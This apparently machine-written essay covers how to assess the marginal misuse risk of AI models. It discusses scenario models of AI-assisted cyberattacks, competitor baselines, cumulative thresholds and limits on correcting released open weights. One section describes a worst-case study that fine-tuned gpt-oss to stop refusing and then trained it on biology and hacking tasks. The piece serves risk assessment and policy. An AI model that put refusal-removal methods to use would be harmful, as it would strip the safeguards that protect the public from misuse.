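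Splitting the route into steps also shows how much a test result matters. A model may be excellent at finding ways into networks, but this adds no harm if the gangs can't carry out the other steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about far larger catastrophes, that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole path. It gives no overall probability. It is also a mistake to dismiss modest help at every step, because a component that raises each of the three chances by a tenth raises the chance of success by about a third.

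### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to states spying on each other. For each scenario, it first estimates the yearly damage if attackers had little or no help from AI. These estimates are based on reports from police, security agencies and companies, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. An expert reviewed each model.

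To link a model's test scores to real attacks, the researchers then used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from programs that pay people for finding them. For selected tasks of increasing difficulty, they asked experts to estimate each number in the scenario, assuming attackers had an AI that could complete the task.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For each number, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their disagreements online and answered again. Each expert had to produce about 50 such sets of estimates, so the researchers didn't repeat the exercise for the other eight scenarios. Instead, they used Claude Sonnet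 4.5 to generate those estimates by simulating five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. Each run picked an expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and multiplied the values to get a yearly loss. Many runs produced a spread of possible losses.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. Losses were even higher with an AI that could complete every task in both tests, and today's models are probably closer to that level. AI raised the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage by amounts that varied by scenario, and none of the four was consistently the most important. An assessor who looks only at success rates could therefore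 miss much of the harm. If the component in the earlier example also raised the number of attempts from 200 to 300, it would add $125 million a year instead of $50 million.

The result of seven out of nine is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the researchers left out scenarios where they expected AI to make no real difference. The phishing result is also shaky, because neither test measures how well a model deceives people and the estimates came from the simulated experts.

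In the ransomware scenario, the two kinds of expert gave similar probability estimates, differing by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, the simulated experts often gave much lower estimates, by up to 70%. Because these gaps multiplied, the resulting increases in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

AI seemed to reduce the damage in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought the AI of the time might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for the world without AI. The narrower ranges left out some of the rare, very expensive attacks, which lowers the estimated average loss even if nobody is any safer.

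Rare outcomes mattered in the human experts' estimates too. The average loss was higher than the loss in at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that other experts could see which inputs they disagree with.

### What a component adds

The $50 million in the ransomware example is a marginal risk, because it leaves out the $100 million of damage that the gangs would have done anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of models with public weights:

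1. Name the threat, the people who might carry it out and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects such as phishing, disinformation and biological weapons. Six of the studies were incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models increase the risk, though their findings may still be correct. The studies had also covered different steps, which helps explain why researchers disagreed so much.

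Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. In one, on sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, but an open model adapted to a particular person makes this much easier for non-experts. Some of these models can run on a phone, and developers can't withdraw them.

They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first. They said this assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. A marginal-risk assessment can go out of date even if the component never changes, and this assumption needs checking again now that AI seems to be helping people find many more flaws.

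The framework doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Its central comparison is between a model and existing tools and other models, but most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026).

A comparison should also give the increase in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

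### When a rival already exists

Suppose that before the new component appears, a rival company's product has already raised the gangs' success rate to 1.4%.

| What attackers can use | Success rate | Successes a year | Damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 1.0% | 2 | $100 million |
| The rival only | 1.4% | 2.8 | $140 million |
| The new component | 1.5% | 3 | $150 million |

The new component adds $50 million of harm a year compared with a world without either component, and $10 million compared with the world as it is. Both figures are correct, but the second is a better guide to what would happen if the developer cancelled the release.

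The $10 million figure depends on the gangs already using the rival. If only half of them know about it, the average success rate is 1.2%. A famous new product that everyone tries would raise it to 1.5% and add $30 million. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) says a company can claim that weakening its safeguards to a competitor's level adds no risk only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The last condition is doubtful, because combining models raised the success rate so much in earlier experiments.

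This reasoning is even weaker for accidents. If a competitor's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to a million people, a second chatbot with the same fault and a million other users roughly doubles the number of people exposed.

By October 2025, six large companies had safety policies that referred at least implicitly to competitors' models. Meta's policy counts a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would meet the definition, because attackers could use the other one. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator can correctly say that its own precautions would have made no difference,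 but some courts would still hold all five operators liable.

### Five small additions

The comparison with existing products causes a larger problem when repeated. Suppose five components appear one after another, and each raises the gangs' success rate by 0.1 percentage points.

| Release | Success rate afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | $10 million | $10 million |
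| 2 | 1.2% | $10 million | $20 million |
| 3 | 1.3% | $10 million | $30 million |
| 4 | 1.4% | $10 million | $40 million |
| 5 | 1.5% | $10 million | $50 million |

If a regulator allows any release that adds less than $15 million a year in harm, all five pass, even though a single component with the same total effect would have failed. The rule would also allow any number of further releases of this size, because each approved component becomes part of the baseline for the next.

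*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and finds that AI developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" for a developer to judge each of its open releases against the one before it.

One response is to fix the baseline at a date before the components existed. Under the $15 million rule, the second release would then fail, because it brings the total to $20 million. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons works this way, comparing the help a model gives with the help available from tools in 2021. But a fixed baseline can block releases for no benefit. If attackers already have a 1.5% success rate, a new component that doesn't change that rate still counts as adding $50 million. The first company is allowed to release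 its product and later ones aren't, even if their products are no more dangerous. The baseline also gets harder to measure each year, as fewer people work without AI.

A moving baseline can instead be set further back. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses such a rule to detect when AI progress is speeding up. If a company releases models less than three months apart, the rule compares the newest one with a model from several releases earlier. In the table, comparing the fifth component with the second would give an addition of $30 million, which fails. This catches a series of small steps only if they come in quick succession.

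A cumulative limit also covers a series of releases spread over a long period. A regulator could allow a total of $30 million of harm a year from all releases after a certain date. If the first three releases used up that allowance, the fourth developer would have to wait until better defences brought the total down. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar "risk budget" for the parts of a single AI system. For releases by competing companies, someone with authority over all of them would have to decide each company's share. A company in a country outside the scheme could still use up the whole allowance.

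European transport rules set a stricter standard: a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions this standard as related to marginal risk. It makes sense for trains because a new train usually replaces an old one. But attackers can still use earlier AI models after a new one is published, so even a model that is safer than its predecessor can add to the total risk.

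For now, the simplest improvement would be for developers to report both figures. A company can use the $10 million figure to decide about its own release, and a government can use the $50 million figure to see how much risk the whole industry has created.

### Testing the worst case before publishing weights

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy for harmful tasks to find out the worst that attackers could do with them. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could bring the model up to a fixed level, the company's "high" threshold, and the trained copy stayed below it. OpenAI also compared the model with existing ones to see whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

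*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* considers an attacker who has technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a similar model from scratch. The researchers first trained the open-weight model to stop refusing requests, which worked almost completely without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version, which could use a web browser, on biology problems and another on hacking exercises.

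| Area | Compared with OpenAI's o3 | Compared with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | Better on one test by a point, worse on the others | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin |
| Biology, tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, the only one tested |
| Cybersecurity | Worse on every test | Not compared |

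Training on hacking exercises hardly helped, because the original model never refused them and failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints.

The test could have missed the true worst case because the researchers had fairly little training data and used simple software around the model. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each of the hardest hacking exercises to solve 75% of them. That many tries would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but not someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer.

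OpenAI gave the rival open models no harmful training, which probably biased the result in the opposite direction by exaggerating how much gpt-oss added. These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much. OpenAI warns in the study that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release makes a clear jump.

A worst-case test can also check whether a protection still works once an attacker has the model. OpenAI cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half and found that this made little difference to the model's biology scores. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro would need the same kind of test.

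These tests are expensive, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends matching the effort to how a model compares with the best closed ones. Open models that exceed them would get the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. This saves effort on weak models, but it could give too little attention to an open model just behind the best closed ones. The closed models have safeguards and monitoring, while an attacker can remove the open model's safeguards, so for misuse, how it compares with the best open model may matter more.

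### What developers can correct after release

Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable. Some dangerous models will therefore probably pass. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model. It can also replace guesses in its scenario model with evidence, for example by counting how many customers try to use the model to plan an attack.

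A developer that publishes the weights loses most of these options. It can ask download sites to remove the files, but it can't delete existing copies, and users can pass them on. It also doesn't see, by default, what people do with the model. Kapoor and colleagues note that specialised hosting companies know which models their customers run and could help with monitoring, but a careful attacker can run the model on a private computer instead.

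Publishing a safer version of a model doesn't solve the problem. Honest deployers install the repaired version of a flawed library because the flaw endangers them, but an attacker has no reason to replace a model that helps with attacks.

Suppose a model turns out to add $50 million of damage a year. If its developer runs it as a service and withdraws it after three months, the total damage is $12.5 million. If the weights are public and the harm continues for four years until defences catch up, the total is $200 million. The damage is 16 times as large in the second case, even though the model's ability and yearly marginal risk are the same.

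Other people can still reduce the harm from a published model. Companies can fix software flaws it helps people find, DNA suppliers can screen orders, and websites can remove versions adapted to make sexual images of real people. How well these defences work depends on how the harm is caused, which is why Kapoor and colleagues included the ease of defence in their framework. A software company can issue a patch within days, but developing a new vaccine takes much longer.

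### Guesses in numbers and guesses in tiers

Critics can fairly call the figures in these models guesses. If each of the four inputs to a scenario model could be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction. In the ransomware study, one expert's estimate was a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. EPSS forecasts attacks on software flaws, and its developers can check the forecasts against what happens in the next 30 days, but nobody can check a scenario model of a rare catastrophe this way.

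Numbers can also mislead people about how much an assessor knows. Users of CVSS often see the score without its assumptions, and people could just as easily repeat an estimate of $50 million without its range. A company that wants to release a model could choose favourable inputs until the total looked acceptable.

Supporters of scenario models reply that risk tiers depend on the same guesses. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines tiers as categories based on expected harm. A company that requires stronger safeguards once a model "significantly" helps novices has implicitly decided how many novices would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage is too much. Two experts who disagree about the tier may never find out why. With a scenario model, they might discover that they agree about the success rate and disagree only about the number of attempts, which they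 could then investigate.

The reply is right about the guesses, but the numbers are still too unreliable to serve as legal limits. US aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Engineers can support such a figure with tests of individual parts and records from many flights. AI developers have no comparable record of attacks, and attackers change their methods when defences improve.

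An imprecise estimate can still settle a decision if every plausible value leads to the same choice. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related technique from climate planning, in which planners test each option against many possible futures. Suppose experts think that a model would add between $10 million and $500 million of damage a year, and a safeguard costing $5 million would prevent most of it. The safeguard is worth buying at either end of the range. But the same range doesn't settle whether to publish the weights if the benefits of publishing are worth $100 million a year. In that case, the developer could offer the model as a monitored service for a few months and see whether the range narrows. The evidence would be incomplete because some attackers would avoid the service, but the developer could still publish the weights later.
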